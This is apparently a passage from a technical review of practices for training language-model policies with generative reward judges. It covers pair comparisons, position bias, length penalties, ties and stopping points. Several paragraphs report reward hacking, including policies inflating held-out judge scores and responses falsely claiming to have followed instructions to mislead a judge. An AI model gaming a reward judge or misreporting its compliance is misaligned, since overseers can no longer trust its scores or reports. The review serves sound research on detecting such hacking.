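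Controlled comparisons only partly support the move to generative judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on user chats with different sources of reward. With Qwen3-8B also serving as an untrained judge, the policy scored 32.7% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, against 25.4% and 26.4% with two scalar models. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval was only half a point higher than with the better scalar model. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 44.3 on open-ended tests with a scalar model and 43.5 with a generative one. The judge's size may matter. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were more accurate at 7B to 8B but improved little up to 70B, while generative judges improved substantially between 7B and 32B.

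### Choosing labels and balancing the order

Lambert cautions that best practices for training reward models are "not strongly established" and depend on the application. Some recommendations are based on controlled tests, but others only on experience.

NVIDIA combined human preference labels with synthetic safety data, while Gnani.AI relied mainly on preference labels from a model. Neither developer compared the two kinds of label. Controlled tests support drawing the response pairs from the policy that the judge will later score. Razin and colleagues found this for scalar models, and Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues found it for generative ones. Both developers recorded how much better one response was than the other. Zhao and colleagues' theory favors this practice, but there is little experimental evidence for it.

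Both developers showed the judge every pair in both orders, which NVIDIA recommends as protection against position bias. By itself, this made almost no difference in J1 and a modest improvement in J4R. Rewards that linked the two orders worked better in both studies.

A consistency reward can also have no effect. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, each correct verdict earned 1 point, plus a bonus point if the majority verdict was right in both orders. The bonus went to all the correct verdicts in a group or to none of them, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled it out. To affect training, the reward has to distinguish between outputs within a group or compare outputs across the two orders.

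### Choosing a format and a starting point

NVIDIA, Moonshot AI and Gnani.AI all had their judges compare responses in pairs. A controlled comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues provides some support for this, as their policy did better with win rates than with separate ratings. In J1, however, the two formats were about equally accurate.

Developers differ in how many pairs they compare. Comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons. For Nano, NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons, or 32 judge calls when each pair is judged in both orders. Gnani.AI also used a ring, but with one call per comparison. Each response appears once in first place and once in second, so a constant position bias cancels out in its total. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses Nano's judge recipe but compares all pairs to get better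 training signals. Neither NVIDIA report includes a test of the ring against all-pairs comparison.

The ring is less noisy than it may seem, because Nano's judge also gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the reward averages these scores. If two scores are equal, a tiebreaker adjusts them using the judge's ranking of the pair, which runs from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). For example, if both responses get 4 and the ranking is 2, the tiebreaker adds 1.5 to the first score and subtracts 1.5 from the second, giving 5.5 and 2.5. The tied pair ends up further apart than a pair scored 5 and 3, so a tiebreaker of this kind can exaggerate small differences.

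*RM-R1* recommends first training a judge to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. In the paper's tests, this added little accuracy over reinforcement learning alone, although the training reward rose more smoothly. NVIDIA skipped the step because its base model could already reason. A test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* supports reinforcement learning as the main stage. A 4B judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a 32B model's reasoning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The test didn't combine the two methods, so it doesn't show whether imitation would have helped as a first stage. Imitation seems most useful for a base model that reasons poorly or tends to write unreadable judgements.

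### Checking for ties and mixing rewards

Several teams recommend measuring ties before a run. Zhang and colleagues provide the tie and uniformity rates for this purpose, though in their experiments fewer ties didn't always mean a better policy. Moonshot AI selects problems of moderate difficulty, and NVIDIA removes problems the starting model always solves.

NVIDIA also moves gradually from easier to harder problems during training. It compared this schedule with random sampling, keeping the proportions of each subject equal. Learning was stable across subjects with the schedule, while random sampling favored easy problems. This is one of the few controlled tests in the laboratories' reports, and it addresses run stability only for tasks whose answers can be checked.

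Near-ties also need attention, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which turns tiny differences into full-sized updates. In the training stage before the one that used a judge, Raj and colleagues never divided by less than 0.05, so a group with a standard deviation of 0.005 would get advantages a tenth of their usual size. They introduced this limit together with other changes, so only their experience supports it, not a test of the limit alone.

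Reported results differ on whether mixing tasks works. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all tasks at once as more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages, whereas Gnani.AI's mixture failed. Unfiltered problems may explain that failure better than mixing does, since NVIDIA's developers filtered their problems by difficulty. For Nano, however, they used the preference judge in a separate stage, between two stages of mostly checkable tasks. DeepSeek replaced its mixed stage with separate specialist models, which it then combined by on-policy distillation.

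### Bounding length

Developers widely agree that length needs some control, and in the SERL experiment, summaries grew quickly without it. They disagree on whether to reward brevity. Raj and colleagues advise against any bonus for an extreme that the policy can reach easily, but NVIDIA used such a bonus for Nano. Within each group of responses, the shortest reasoning received half a point more than the longest, regardless of the response's quality, and another half point if the response was also in the top fifth for quality. The same bonuses applied to answer length. The developers report that verbosity fell by 30% without loss of accuracy, and they used the method again for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

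Nobody has compared the two approaches in the same run, so the conflict is unresolved. Nano's judge didn't see the reasoning either, so its policy had a similar incentive to stop reasoning. The bonus for good responses may have helped, or the second stage of checkable tasks may have restored reasoning where it was needed.

Limits that penalize only excess length look safer. Moonshot AI sets a token budget for each type of task, and cuts off and penalizes responses that exceed it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run in which responses longer than 32,768 tokens receive a penalty that grows to at most 0.25, but only if they score no better than their group's average. Nemotron's developers still added a small reward for relative brevity late in that run, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

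### Holding out a second judge and stopping

The controlled studies routinely keep one evaluator out of training. This exposed reward hacking in many experiments, but the Llama policy trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues also received undeservedly high scores from the held-out judges. The choice of evaluator can also affect which training judge looks better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, answer-only judges usually provided the better training reward, but a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

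Tests with known answers are a useful addition to a judge's scores. At Gnani.AI, extraction and translation tests revealed damage even as the judge's score rose. Moonshot AI separately checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, which is one way to mislead a judge.

The judge and the policy each need their own stopping point. Gnani.AI used the version of its judge from step 100 because later versions were worse. In controlled tests, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also found that a partly trained judge can provide better rewards than a later, more accurate version. The policy can also get worse if its training continues too long. In the same study, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 with a trained 4B reasoning judge, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge.

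To limit drift, Raj and colleagues took their policy from step 20 of the judge stage, although the judge scored another checkpoint higher. Stopping early didn't prevent the losses in extraction and translation, which had already appeared by that step.
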